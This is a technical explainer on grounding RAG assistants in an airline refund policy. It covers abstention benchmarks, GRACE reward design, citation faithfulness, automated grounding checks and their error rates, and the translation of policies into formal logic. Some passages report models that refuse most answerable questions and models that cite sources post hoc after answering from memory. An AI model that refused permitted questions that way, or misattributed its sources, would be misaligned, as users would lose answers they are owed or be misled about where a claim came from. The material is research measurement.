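| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

No model did well on both. The middle column would probably be lower in ordinary use, because even the answerable questions here contain a mild defect. With ten passages, Amazon's Nova Premier answered 53.7% of the questions it should have refused. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens (fragments of words) for extra reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

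*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 491 questions that people had asked systems at Chinese companies, in fields such as law, medicine, energy and finance. It pairs them with flawed search results to make 983 cases. The results include irrelevant documents in 447 cases, lack the needed information in 227, and contradict each other in 309. The team created most of the gaps and contradictions artificially because they were rare in the company logs. Each question also comes with about eight instructions on average, on matters such as format, tone, audience and how to treat evidence.

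Across 13 models, the rate of correct refusals on the questions with gaps ranged from 6.6% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 42.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate of pointing out contradictions ranged from 18.5% for GPT-4.1 to 44.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Miao and colleagues score refusals only on the questions with gaps, so they don't report how often models refused needlessly. This makes it hard to tell how much of Claude Opus 4.5's lead in refusals comes from better judgement and how much from general caution.

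The results in *EnterpriseRAG* look very different from Mohammadi's, where a one-sentence instruction removed nearly all gap-filling. This may be partly because Mohammadi's models had a short text and one instruction about how to use it, while those in *EnterpriseRAG* had many documents and a list of competing instructions. On the cases with irrelevant documents, the best model followed 83.8% of the individual instructions but satisfied all of them at once in only 26.8% of answers. Telling the models how to handle evidence helped them report contradictions, but it significantly improved refusals in only two of the 13 models. If competing instructions are the problem, an airline might do better to check whether the passages support an answer in one step and handle the tone and layout in another.

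The models in both benchmarks are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may abstain more reliably.

### Training with GRACE

Further training changes the model's parameters, so the preference for evidence no longer depends on an instruction alone. But Chen and colleagues object that the usual training for abstention bases the reward only on the outcome, so a model earns a reward for a correct answer even if it recalled the answer and the passages didn't contain it. The model therefore learns which questions it can answer instead of which ones the passages answer.

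*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ties the reward to the evidence instead. It runs several search methods on each training question, then makes sure the supporting passages are present in half the cases and replaces them in the other half with distractors that a search might plausibly return. Before answering, the model must either copy the key sentences into an evidence block or mark the evidence as insufficient in a block that relies on its own knowledge.

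The reward R builds up in stages, each of which the model reaches only by passing the one before:

1. An output in the required format earns 0.5. Any other output earns nothing, and scoring stops.
2. The right choice between the two blocks earns another 1. After a wrong choice the total stays at 0.5.
3. If the evidence was sufficient and the model chose the evidence block, it earns a content reward as well:

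$$R_c = \alpha \cdot \text{overlap}(\text{quoted evidence}, \text{key sentences}) + \beta \cdot \text{overlap}(\text{answer}, \text{right answer})$$

The overlap measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The weights α and β set how much the evidence and the answer count. When the model correctly marks the evidence as insufficient, its total is 1.5, and any answer it adds from memory does not affect the score, even if it is correct.

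Training then has the model write several outputs for each question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable.

The arithmetic of this reward leans towards answering. Let p be the probability that the evidence is sufficient and c the content reward the model can expect if it is. Choosing the evidence block earns 0.5 + p(1 + c) on average, and choosing the other block earns 0.5 + (1 − p). So the evidence block pays better whenever

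$$p > \frac{1}{2+c}$$

With c = 0.8, that threshold is about 36%. A model that maximises this reward would answer even when the evidence is probably insufficient. An organisation that considers wrong answers worse than abstentions could raise the reward for correctly marking the evidence as insufficient.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia passages. The table compares the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B before and after training.

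| | QASPER, before | QASPER, after | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when evidence was sufficient | 78.8% | 74.3% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| Correctly marked evidence as insufficient | 42.2% | 74.9% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Overall | 72.5% | 74.4% | 77.8% | 81.2% |

The large gain is in recognising insufficient evidence on QASPER, but the model lost 4.6 points on questions it could answer. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B got worse at recognising insufficient evidence and better at answering. Before training, it refused far too often, catching 89.2% of the insufficient cases but answering only 27.4% of the others correctly. After training, it caught 44.6% of the insufficient cases and answered 88.9% of the others correctly. That fits a reward that favours answering, though Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once and tested no large ones. The method also needs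 training questions for which people have marked the key sentences, and few organisations have those for their own policies.

In the same tests, other rewards produced models that were less balanced between answering and refusing. An 8-billion-parameter model from an earlier method, TrustAlign, detected 97.6% of the insufficient cases on QASPER but answered only 9.7% of the answerable questions correctly. One from ARENA, whose reward does not account for missing evidence, detected 0.4% of the insufficient cases. Nunepalli trained a small controller to choose between searching and refusing, with a reward that weighted cost heavily. It refused 95.5% of 200 questions and answered 1.5% correctly.

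A model trained with GRACE may still answer from memory under its warning. An organisation that permits only approved answers can easily delete such an answer with ordinary software, because it has its own marker.

### Citations that support and citations that explain

Requiring a citation for each claim lets readers check the answer and lets software reject any claim without one. Two measures of citation quality are citation recall, the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

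Suppose the airline's model gives the passenger three statements:

- She is entitled to a refund (citing B and A).
- She has 60 days from departure to claim (citing D).
- The money will arrive within a week (citing C).

Citations fully support two of the three statements, so recall is 67%. Of the four citations, only B and D support their statements, so precision is 50%. An answer with a few correct citations and many uncited claims can have perfect precision and poor recall.

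In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people judge the citations of four AI search services. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Those services are several generations old and searched the open web, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current assistant would perform with a small document set. They show, however, that a citation can look authoritative without supporting the claim, a problem that also affects legal research tools. An automated source check can test for unsupported claims.

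A model may not have taken a claim from the passage it cites, even if the passage supports the claim. It can produce "60 days" from its parameters and then cite clause D because D happens to agree. The airline can check for this by changing clause D to 45 days in a test copy. If the model still writes "60 days" and cites D, it wasn't relying on D. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls this kind of citation post-rationalisation and reports that up to 57% of citations in its experiments did not reflect genuine reliance on the cited document.

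The distinction matters to the airline, even if a customer only wants to know whether the answer is right today, because a model that answers from memory will keep giving the 60-day answer after the policy changes. Running the editing test before each model update would be sensible.

Anthropic's Citations feature, released in 2025, ties claims in a model's answer to exact passages. A developer supplies documents with the question, and the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. The answer comes back in segments, with pointers from the claims to the sentences meant to support them. Software copies the cited text from the document, so the model can't misquote it or cite a passage that doesn't exist. However, the model still writes each claim and chooses which sentences to cite. It could tell the passenger "no refund is due" and cite clause A, and the pointer would be valid even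 though the claim was wrong.

### Answers made only of quotations

The strictest method lets the model select sentences but not write them. Software numbers every sentence in the retrieved passages, and the model returns only a list of numbers. The software rejects any number that doesn't match a sentence and prints the chosen sentences word for word. An empty list counts as abstention. Software should enforce the format because Miao and colleagues found that models broke instructions about citing quoted evidence especially often.

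A model limited in this way can't invent a taxi allowance or turn "usually" into "always". Knowledge from training can still affect which sentences it picks, but every word the customer reads comes from an approved document.

The selection can still mislead. Quoting only clause A, for example, is accurate but gives the passenger at the gate the wrong answer. A sentence can also lose its meaning without the sentences around it. Printing the whole clause with its heading helps, but makes answers longer. If the search returns last year's version of clause D, the answer will accurately quote last year's deadline to the customer.

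Quotation also leaves the customer to apply the rules, because the policy contains nothing about this passenger, her flight or the date of her claim. If she asks on day 61, the system can only show her clauses B and D, and she has to count the days herself. An airline that wants the assistant to add "so you are too late" has to let the model write its own sentence. The quotations can support that sentence but can't guarantee that it is correct.

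## Scoring whether the passages support an answer

Unless an assistant only prints quotations, the model writes some of the sentences in its answers, and any of these can contain claims that the passages don't support. A source check looks for such sentences after the model finishes the answer, normally before the customer reads it.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose the airline's model has clauses A, B and D and tells the passenger turned away at the gate: "You are entitled to a refund. You must claim within 60 days of departure. We will also pay for your taxi home." A typical check then takes four steps:

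1. Software splits the answer into claims. Here each sentence is one claim.
2. A second model compares each claim with the passages and estimates whether they support it.
3. Software combines the estimates into a score for the whole answer.
4. Software compares the score with a threshold and passes or blocks the answer.

All the judgement happens in the second step. *ThinknCheck* (2026) gives a typical prompt, in which the model must decide whether a document entails a claim "only using the facts in the document". The model writes brief reasoning and then YES or NO.

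A similar question can also produce a number, because software can read off the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) turns them into a score for each claim:

$$P(\text{support})=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.08, the score is 0.9. That system applies a threshold of 0.5 to each claim instead of using a combined score, so it can delete or repair the taxi promise and keep the other two sentences.

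Nobody has calibrated the scores against real outcomes, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the passages support nine out of ten such claims. An airline can learn what the scores mean for its own answers only by having people label a few hundred of them and counting the errors at each threshold. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that most checkers give scores near the ends of their range, so moving the threshold slightly may change few verdicts.

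How the claim scores are combined matters more. If the refund and deadline claims score 0.95 each and the taxi claim scores 0.1, the average is 0.67, which passes a threshold of 0.5, but the lowest score fails it. Averaging gets worse as answers get longer. Nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.1 average 0.865, which would pass even a strict threshold. Using the lowest score avoids this but rejects more good answers. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, independently of each other, an answer with ten supported claims has an 18% chance of failing.

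### Small classifiers, claim checkers and judge models

MiniCheck is a small classifier trained only to decide whether a document supports a sentence. Its best version has 770 million parameters. Running it on a test set of 13,000 claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4, which was about equally accurate at the time.

Most of that performance came from the training examples. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim followed only from two sentences read together. It then rewrote each document without one of those sentences, so that the new version no longer fully supported the same claim. A classifier trained on such pairs has to look for support for every part of a claim and can't rely on the claim's general resemblance to the document. *GauntletScore* (2026) still uses the test set, LLM-AggreFact, and reports matching the best published checkers on it.

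MiniCheck scores a sentence c against each document D separately and keeps the best result:

$$\text{score}(c)=\max_j M(D_j,c)$$

Scoring each clause as a separate document works poorly for policies. Only clauses B and D together support "You can get a refund if you claim within 60 days". "No refund is due" gets a high score from clause A, so the low score from clause B has no effect. An airline should instead join the clauses into one input, which the paper notes is possible.

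*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) breaks answers into smaller pieces by having a language model rewrite them as triplets of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (passenger denied boarding, is entitled to, refund). A checker then labels each triplet as entailment if it follows from the passages, contradiction if it conflicts with them, or neutral if they don't settle it. The taxi promise would be neutral, and a 30-day deadline would be a contradiction. Software can report the share of each label or apply the strict rule, which gives the whole answer the label of its worst triplet.

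Both papers found little benefit in splitting sentences into single facts or phrases, and only the rigid triplet format improved on checking sentences. In MiniCheck's tests, splitting sentences into single facts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, lowered MiniCheck's own by 1.4 points and multiplied the cost by two to four. Hu and colleagues found that checking triplets beat checking whole responses by about 10 points, on a measure that averages performance over the three labels. Checking sentences already gained 5 of those points, and splitting sentences into phrases lost 3.5.

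A triplet has no place for a condition, which is a drawback for refund policies. "You are entitled to a refund if you did not travel" can easily become an unconditional entitlement and a separate fact about travel, and the passages might support both even though the original sentence is wrong. Whole sentences are probably the safer unit for rules.

Large models used as judges can read the whole answer at once. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a Google benchmark that works this way. Each task has a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the model must write a long answer using only the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, in which the judges are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge passes or fails the whole answer, and one ungrounded claim fails it. The final score averages the two judges' pass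 rates, because a model tends to favour its own output.

A model could do well on such a test by saying very little. If asked why revenue fell in the third quarter, it might answer that the company "faced challenges", which the report supports but which doesn't explain the fall. The judges therefore also decide whether each answer addresses the request, and they fail any that doesn't.

### Amazon's contextual grounding check

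AWS's contextual grounding check takes a grounding source (usually the retrieved passages), the user's question and the model's response, and scores grounding and relevance separately. The customer can set a threshold for each score from 0 to 0.99. AWS doesn't allow a threshold of 1 because it would block everything.

AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024) demonstrates the check with a bank's list of fees, using thresholds of 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance. The source has five statements:

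- Opening a checking account is free.
- Maintaining one costs $10 a month.
- International transfers carry a 1% charge.
- Domestic transfers are free.
- The charge for paying a credit card bill late is 23.99%.

In an example from AWS's documentation, a user asks for the transaction charge on a credit card, and the model answers that it is 23.99%. The answer is relevant because it gives a credit card charge. But it is ungrounded, because the source gives that figure only for late payment and doesn't mention transaction charges, so the check blocks it. A search for matching words and numbers would probably miss the error, because the source contains "credit card", "charge" and "23.99%", so the check has to detect that the answer attaches the number to the wrong fee.

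The opposite error is an answer that is grounded but irrelevant. In one example, a user asked about transaction charges on a checking account, and the model gave the monthly fee. The source supports that answer, but the response failed on relevance.

The relevance test is fairly lenient. The software processes a response in chunks, and AWS counts the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is. A good answer followed by three paragraphs about other fees therefore passes. This also means that when an assistant displays its answer as the model writes it, the user may have read all of an irrelevant response before the check marks it.

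The source can have up to 100,000 characters, or roughly 16,000 words, which is plenty for a handful of clauses. The response can have up to 5,000 characters and the question up to 1,000, or about 160 words. A passenger describing a whole disrupted journey could easily exceed the question limit.

AWS offers the check in two tiers. The Classic tier lowers the grounding score for anything in the response that the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. The Standard tier supports answers that include reasoning or conversation, and it gives more consistent scores to differently worded answers with the same meaning.

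For the passenger who claims on day 61, the most useful answer is "Your claim is one day too late." Clause D gives only the 60-day limit, so this answer is a very simple inference. It would score lower under the Classic tier, which suits assistants that stay close to the source's wording. The Standard tier fits better, but it relies on the checking model to judge which inferences are sound, and a passenger's entitlement often depends on that.

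The same answer can score differently in the two tiers, so AWS advises customers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching. It suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 for conversational uses of Standard. Updating the configuration without naming a tier switches the customer back to Classic, the default, so an unrelated change could cause an assistant to start blocking good answers.

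### How often leading models add unsupported claims

Published rates vary widely. On FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the best score, 74.2%, so about a quarter of its answers failed. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. The failures include answers that gave too little information and answers that were ungrounded.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, gets much lower rates from a different task. Its leaderboard has models summarise more than 7,700 articles. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. When the current version of the leaderboard came out in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Refusals don't count, so a model that declines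 the hard articles can get a lower rate. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

Surprisingly, a small, cheap model did best. Vectara prompts models not to infer anything, and models that reason at length may be more likely to draw conclusions the article only implies. If so, part of the gap comes from the strict definition and would matter less to an organisation that welcomes sound inferences.

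The 3% to 9% that Tripathi and colleagues found on company questions is closer to Vectara's range than to Google's. An airline whose assistant writes short answers from a few clauses should probably expect a rate below 10%. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better.

### How accurate the checks are

Both leaderboards depend on automatic checks, which make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges' ratings with human ratings of 320 answers. The reported precision and recall imply that the human raters considered 252 answers grounded and 68 ungrounded, and give the following counts.

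| Judge | Agreed with human raters | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.6% | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.9% | 33 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the older prompt | 80.9% | 10 | 3 |
| Passing every answer | 78.8% | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human raters most often, but it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers, which made it nearly useless as a check. Overall accuracy is misleading when most answers are grounded. Cheng and colleagues instead chose their judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on grounded and ungrounded answers equally.

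The two chosen judges would have failed 30% of these answers on average, while the human raters failed 21%. If the judges had the same error rates on FACTS Grounding, a model that never added an unsupported claim would score only about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% is therefore more impressive than it seems, although the judges' error rates may well differ on newer models' answers.

Vectara's detector may have the opposite fault. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page of benchmark results, lists precision and recall figures from March 2026 for several detectors on the same set of answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flagged.

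| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | 100% | 26.9% |
| MetaQA | 94.1% | 21.6% |
| Lettuce | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| RT4CHART | 84.5% | 71.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3% | 14.3% |

Four of the five detectors missed more than 70% of the hallucinated answers. If the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard misses as many, a reported rate of 3.3% would mean a true rate of about 12%. The leaderboard uses a commercial version, which may be better than the version tested. Still, Google's judges seem to fail too many answers and Vectara's detector too few, which could explain part of the large gap between the leaderboards.

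Giving the judge worked examples can help. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, a judge model that receives a range of hallucinations that people have marked, and reports that this substantially improves automatic evaluation. An organisation could give its own judge marked examples of its assistant's past mistakes.

In 2024 AWS advertised that its safeguards filter over 75% of hallucinated responses. That figure is of little use to a buyer who doesn't also know how many good responses the safeguards block.

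### The base rate

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 answers, and the passages fail to support 50 of them. The source check catches 80% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

- It catches 0.8 × 50 = 40 unsupported answers, and the other 10 pass.
- It wrongly flags 0.1 × 950 = 95 supported answers.
- It therefore flags 135 answers, of which 95, or 70%, are good.

In general, if a share b of answers is unsupported, and the check flags a share r of those and a share f of the supported ones, the share of flags that are correct is

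$$\frac{b\,r}{b\,r+(1-b)\,f}$$

With b = 0.05, r = 0.8 and f = 0.1, this is 0.04 / 0.135, or about 30%. Most flags are wrong because supported answers are much more common than unsupported ones. Of 1,000 answers, 950 are supported, and flagging 10% of those produces 95 false flags, compared with 40 correct ones.

The check is still useful because it reduces the share of unsupported answers among those customers read from 5% to about 1.2% (10 in 865). But it also flags 95 good answers, which customers then don't get or an employee has to review.

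When an assistant gives fewer unsupported answers, a larger share of the check's flags are mistakes. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are unsupported, the same check catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 good ones, so 93% of its flags are mistakes. Employees who review the flagged answers may start approving all of them. For the same reason, a detector's precision on a benchmark full of hallucinations doesn't predict its precision on an assistant that rarely hallucinates. The shares of good and bad answers it flags on the benchmark are better predictors, provided that the benchmark's answers are similar to the assistant's.

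Applying the measured rates to the original 1,000 answers shows how different the choices are.

| Check | Unsupported answers caught (of 50) | Good answers flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 | 95 |
| GPT-5 as a FACTS judge | 34 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a FACTS judge | 24 | 158 |
| Vectara's detector, as in Wizwand's figures | 13 | 0 |

The FACTS judges would probably do better on an airline's short answers than on long ones, where one disputed claim fails the whole text. Vectara's zero comes from one test and is a little too good to rely on. An airline that blocks flagged answers automatically might still prefer a detector like Vectara's, because it would block few good answers. An airline that has staff to review flags, and for which a wrong promise is expensive, would want to catch more unsupported answers.

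### Missing exceptions and false sources

Even a perfect source check would pass some wrong answers. If the search finds only clause A for the passenger turned away at the gate, the answer "no refund is due" should get a high grounding score, even though clause B makes it wrong.

Improving the checking model can't fix this. If a second airline's policy had clause A but no clause B, the check could receive the same question, passage and answer, and the answer would be right. Because the inputs are identical in both cases, the check has no basis for passing one answer and blocking the other.

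The check can even block the right answer. If the model had learned from other airlines' policies that passengers denied boarding usually get their money back, and gave her that answer, the check would flag it because clause A doesn't support it.

Wrong or outdated sources cause the same problem. If the index returns last year's version of clause D, the check rewards an answer that repeats last year's deadline and penalises one that gives the current deadline. It would also pass most of the planted errors that Setiawan's models copied from altered passages, since those passages supported them.

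An answer can also leave out information in the passages. "You are entitled to a refund" is grounded in clause B, but a passenger who isn't told about the 60-day limit may claim too late. Hu and colleagues state that RefChecker ignores what a response leaves out. The FACTS judges fail answers that contain too little information, but the refund answer addresses the question directly and would probably pass.

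For a short policy, the airline can reduce the problem by giving the check more text than the model had. A refund policy of a few pages fits within AWS's limit of 100,000 characters, so the whole policy can serve as the grounding source even when the search returned only clause A. The checking model then has clause B in its input, but it still has to recognise that B overrides A. Using the whole policy doesn't help if the source is false, for example because the airline changed its deadline and nobody updated the approved document.

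## Turning a policy document into formal rules

A source check can't detect a clause that the search missed. Rule checking avoids this problem by translating the whole policy into logic before anyone asks a question, so every later check uses every rule. But if the translation drops an exception, every later check will miss it.

### From text to a policy model

AWS's system builds the policy model in its first stage, which An and colleagues describe in five steps:

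1. Software splits the document into stretches of text, because language models reason less reliably over long inputs.
2. A language model picks out the statements in each stretch that it can express in logic, and writes variables, types and rules for them.
3. If a formula is malformed, software returns the error to the model, which corrects it.
4. Software combines the results. It computes an embedding for each variable, groups similar variables and replaces each group with a single variable. Variables that share a name but fall into different groups get new names.
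5. Software removes duplicate rules, then looks for contradictory rules, unused variables and sets of rules that have no variables in common.

The fourth step matters because a solver attaches no meaning to names. If one rule uses `wasDeniedBoarding` and another uses `boardingRefused`, the solver treats them as unrelated facts. But merging names by similarity can also combine facts that are different. For example, merging "days since departure" with "days since purchase" would make clause D count from the wrong date.

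Each variable has a type: true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, or one value from a fixed list. It also has a description in ordinary language, which language models later use to match a customer's words to the variable. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If a description is vague, a model can translate "I've worked here for 2 years" into the value 2 for a variable that counts months.

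### One clause in SMT-LIB

The rules are in SMT-LIB, a standard notation that many solvers accept. Clause C gives a refund to a passenger whose flight is delayed by five hours or more and who does not travel. In SMT-LIB it could be:

```
(declare-const delayHours Real)
(declare-const didPassengerTravel Bool)
(declare-const isRefundEligible Bool)
(assert (=> (and (>= delayHours 5.0) (not didPassengerTravel))
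            isRefundEligible))
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `declare-const` | Introduces a variable, with its name and type |
| `Real`, `Bool` | A decimal number; a value that is true or false |
| `assert` | Adds a formula that has to be true in every case |
| `=>` | "If … then": the condition comes first, then the conclusion |
| `and` | True when both of the formulas after it are true |
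| `>=` | "Is at least" |
| `not` | Turns true into false and false into true |
| `( )` | Group an operator with the things it applies to |

SMT-LIB puts each operator before the things it applies to, so `(>= delayHours 5.0)` means that the delay is at least five hours. With d for the delay, t for "travelled" and r for "entitled to a refund", the rule in ordinary mathematical notation is

$$(d \geq 5 \,\wedge\, \neg t) \Rightarrow r$$

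An if-then formula is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. This one therefore rules out the case where a passenger gave up after six hours and is not entitled to a refund. It doesn't determine whether a passenger is entitled to a refund after a three-hour delay.

The clause does not specify whether the five hours apply to departure or arrival, so whoever writes the description of `delayHours` for the formula has to choose.

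AWS's rules can't use "for all" or "there exists", so each rule describes a single case. An and colleagues think this is enough because people write policies for other people, and such policies rarely need those phrases. A rule about every passenger in a group booking would need a workaround, such as a variable that counts the adults.

### Exceptions and contradictions

The clauses are harder to translate together than separately. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns that all rules apply at once in formal logic and that none takes priority over another. A sentence-by-sentence translation of clauses A and B gives:

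```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel))
    (not isRefundEligible))
(=> wasDeniedBoarding isRefundEligible)
```

A solver can find the conflict by looking for a case that meets the conditions of both rules, such as the passenger at the gate. The rules are consistent for everyone else, but together they imply that nobody like her can exist, so the check can only report that her case is impossible.

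The repair is to write the exceptions into clause A and the deadline into clauses B and C:

```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)
         (not wasDeniedBoarding) (< delayHours 5.0))
    (not isRefundEligible))
(=> (and wasDeniedBoarding (<= daysSinceDeparture 60))
    isRefundEligible)
(=> (and (>= delayHours 5.0) (not didPassengerTravel)
         (<= daysSinceDeparture 60))
    isRefundEligible)
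(=> (> daysSinceDeparture 60) (not isRefundEligible))
```

No case now leads to opposite conclusions, but the general rule has to list every exception. If the airline later adds an exception for bereavement, someone has to edit clause A as well as write the new rule.

A careless fix for contradictory rules can lose information. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example in which one rule makes all full-time employees eligible for leave and another makes anyone with six months' service or less ineligible. It suggests replacing them with one rule that makes full-time employees with more than six months' service eligible. This removes the contradiction, but the new rule doesn't imply that a new employee is ineligible. Adding the six-month condition to the first rule and keeping the second would resolve the contradiction without losing that information.

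### How people check the rules

AWS lets people inspect the rules in either SMT-LIB or structured English. The English comes from fixed templates such as "if … then …" rather than a language model, which might introduce errors. A fidelity report also breaks the source document into single statements and links each one to the rules and variables based on it. This helps the person who wrote the policy, who may not read logic. If a statement has no linked rules or variables, the translation may have missed it.

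Carefully inspecting every rule gives strong assurance but becomes difficult when many rules interact, so AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends two kinds of test. In one, a solver generates a situation that the rules allow, and an expert decides whether it should be possible. Suppose the translation turned clause D into a rule about "valid claims" and never connected valid claims to refunds. The solver might then generate a case in which a passenger was denied boarding, claims on day 75 and is entitled to a refund. An expert at the airline would reject that case, and the software would propose a change to the rules.

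These situations don't involve translating customers' language, so if one is wrong, the error is in the rules. But they contain only variables the model already has. If the translation of the policy had missed clause D, the model might have no variable for days, and then no generated situation would mention day 75.

The other kind of test is a question and answer with the expected result, usually written by a person. A test answer about day 75 would expose the missing variable because the system couldn't fully translate the answer. However, a failed test doesn't show whether the rules or the translation caused the failure.

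Software can now do some of the repairs too. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a feature that works out which changes would make a policy model pass its tests. An organisation that uses it should set some tests aside, because passing the tests that guided the changes is weak evidence that the model matches the document.

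### The Ryanair refund policy

An and colleagues tried this process on Ryanair's refund policy. They used 62 test items to compare a policy model as the software produced it with one that people had corrected. Some items were statements copied from the policy, some were questions and answers from a language model, and the rest came from three people. The answer was right in 44 items and not right in the other 18.

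| | Without human vetting | With human vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed (of 44) | 11 (25%) | 20 (45.5%) |
| False approvals (of 18) | 2 | 0 |

The software had translated the policy's broad opening rule without the exceptions from later sections. For a test item in which a passenger denied boarding was eligible, the system reported a contradiction and returned the two rules that caused it, so the reviewers knew where to look. An and colleagues describe such missed exceptions as a recurring pattern.

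Other problems came from the policy itself. The clause on five-hour delays may or may not cover people who flew anyway. The policy also refers to a death before the day of travel but doesn't specify what happens if someone dies on the day. Neither a solver nor a better language model can settle these questions, because the answers depend on what the airline intended.

The corrections took several person-hours. The system passed substantially more right answers afterward, but the fall from two false approvals to none could be luck. A system that wrongly approved 15% of bad answers would have about a one in twenty chance of approving none of 18. The reviewers had also run some of the tests while correcting the rules, and only about a third of the tests were held out. Even after the corrections, the system passed fewer than half of the right answers.

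### Longer documents

An and colleagues also ran the software on a 274-page document. The software produced 600 types, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, and these counts grew smoothly with document length. The researchers don't report how many of the rules were correct.

Reviewing that many rules at two minutes each would take about 49 hours. Any two of them might conflict, and there are more than a million pairs, too many for people to compare by hand. Software has to find the contradictions, but people still have to decide how to resolve each one.

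AWS's public service limits each source document to 50,000 characters, according to *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*. At roughly four characters per token, the 274 pages would need about 11 uploads. AWS advises starting with one section and testing it before merging in the next, because ten well-tested rules are more useful than a hundred untested ones. It also suggests first having a language model rewrite dense documents as if-then rules, but warns that the rewrite can drop exceptions.

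### Other ways to write exceptions

Researchers were translating legislation into logic long before language models. In 1986, Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a logic programming language (*Confidently Wrong*, 2026). Prolog can treat a statement it fails to prove as false, which makes exceptions much easier to write.

Answer set programming uses the same idea. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) explains a rule of the form "A if B, not C" as: derive A if one can derive B and cannot derive C. The airline's clauses could become:

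```
no_refund(P) :- operated(P), stayed_behind(P), not exception(P).
exception(P) :- denied_boarding(P).
exception(P) :- long_delay(P).
```

P stands for any passenger, `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". A bereavement exception would need one more line, with no change to the general rule.

This convenience becomes a problem when a customer leaves something out. If the passenger at the gate doesn't mention that the airline denied her boarding, this program can't derive an exception and concludes that she gets no refund. The repaired SMT-LIB rules would leave her case undecided, because `wasDeniedBoarding` could be either true or false. Those rules are safer for an assistant talking to customers, who seldom know which facts matter.

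Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog for querying databases, has no "not" in its basic form, so adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Extended versions allow "not" if the program can settle every exception before it applies the general rule, as it could here. In defeasible deontic logic, which represents obligations and permissions, whoever writes the rules instead states which of two conflicting rules prevails. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) calls this the superiority relation.

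*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language of the same name for statutes. Laws usually state the general case first and modify it later, while programmers tend to list the special cases first. Catala follows the order of the law, so each paragraph of the statute can sit directly above its code. For example, a US tax rule exempts up to $250,000 of profit from selling a home, and a later paragraph raises this limit to $500,000 for certain married couples. The programmer marks the later definition with the keyword `exception`. Without the keyword, a qualifying couple would have two limits, and the program would stop with an error.

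A Catala definition with exceptions works as follows:

- If one exception applies, its result counts.
- If no exception applies and the general condition holds, the general result counts.
- If no exception applies and the general condition fails, there is no result.
- If two or more exceptions apply, the program reports a conflict.

For the airline, this would catch the conflict that arises when a passenger is denied boarding on a flight that is also six hours late. Clauses B and C both apply as exceptions to A, so the program would stop, even though both give her a refund. The airline would have to combine the two clauses or rank one above the other. Merigoux and colleagues regard such a conflict as a sign of a programming error or a serious flaw in the law.

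In Cedar, AWS's language for controlling what AI agents may do, a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026, *Prove It, Part 2*). This suits access to patient records, but it would get the refund policy wrong if clause A were a prohibition and clause B a permission, because A would always override B.

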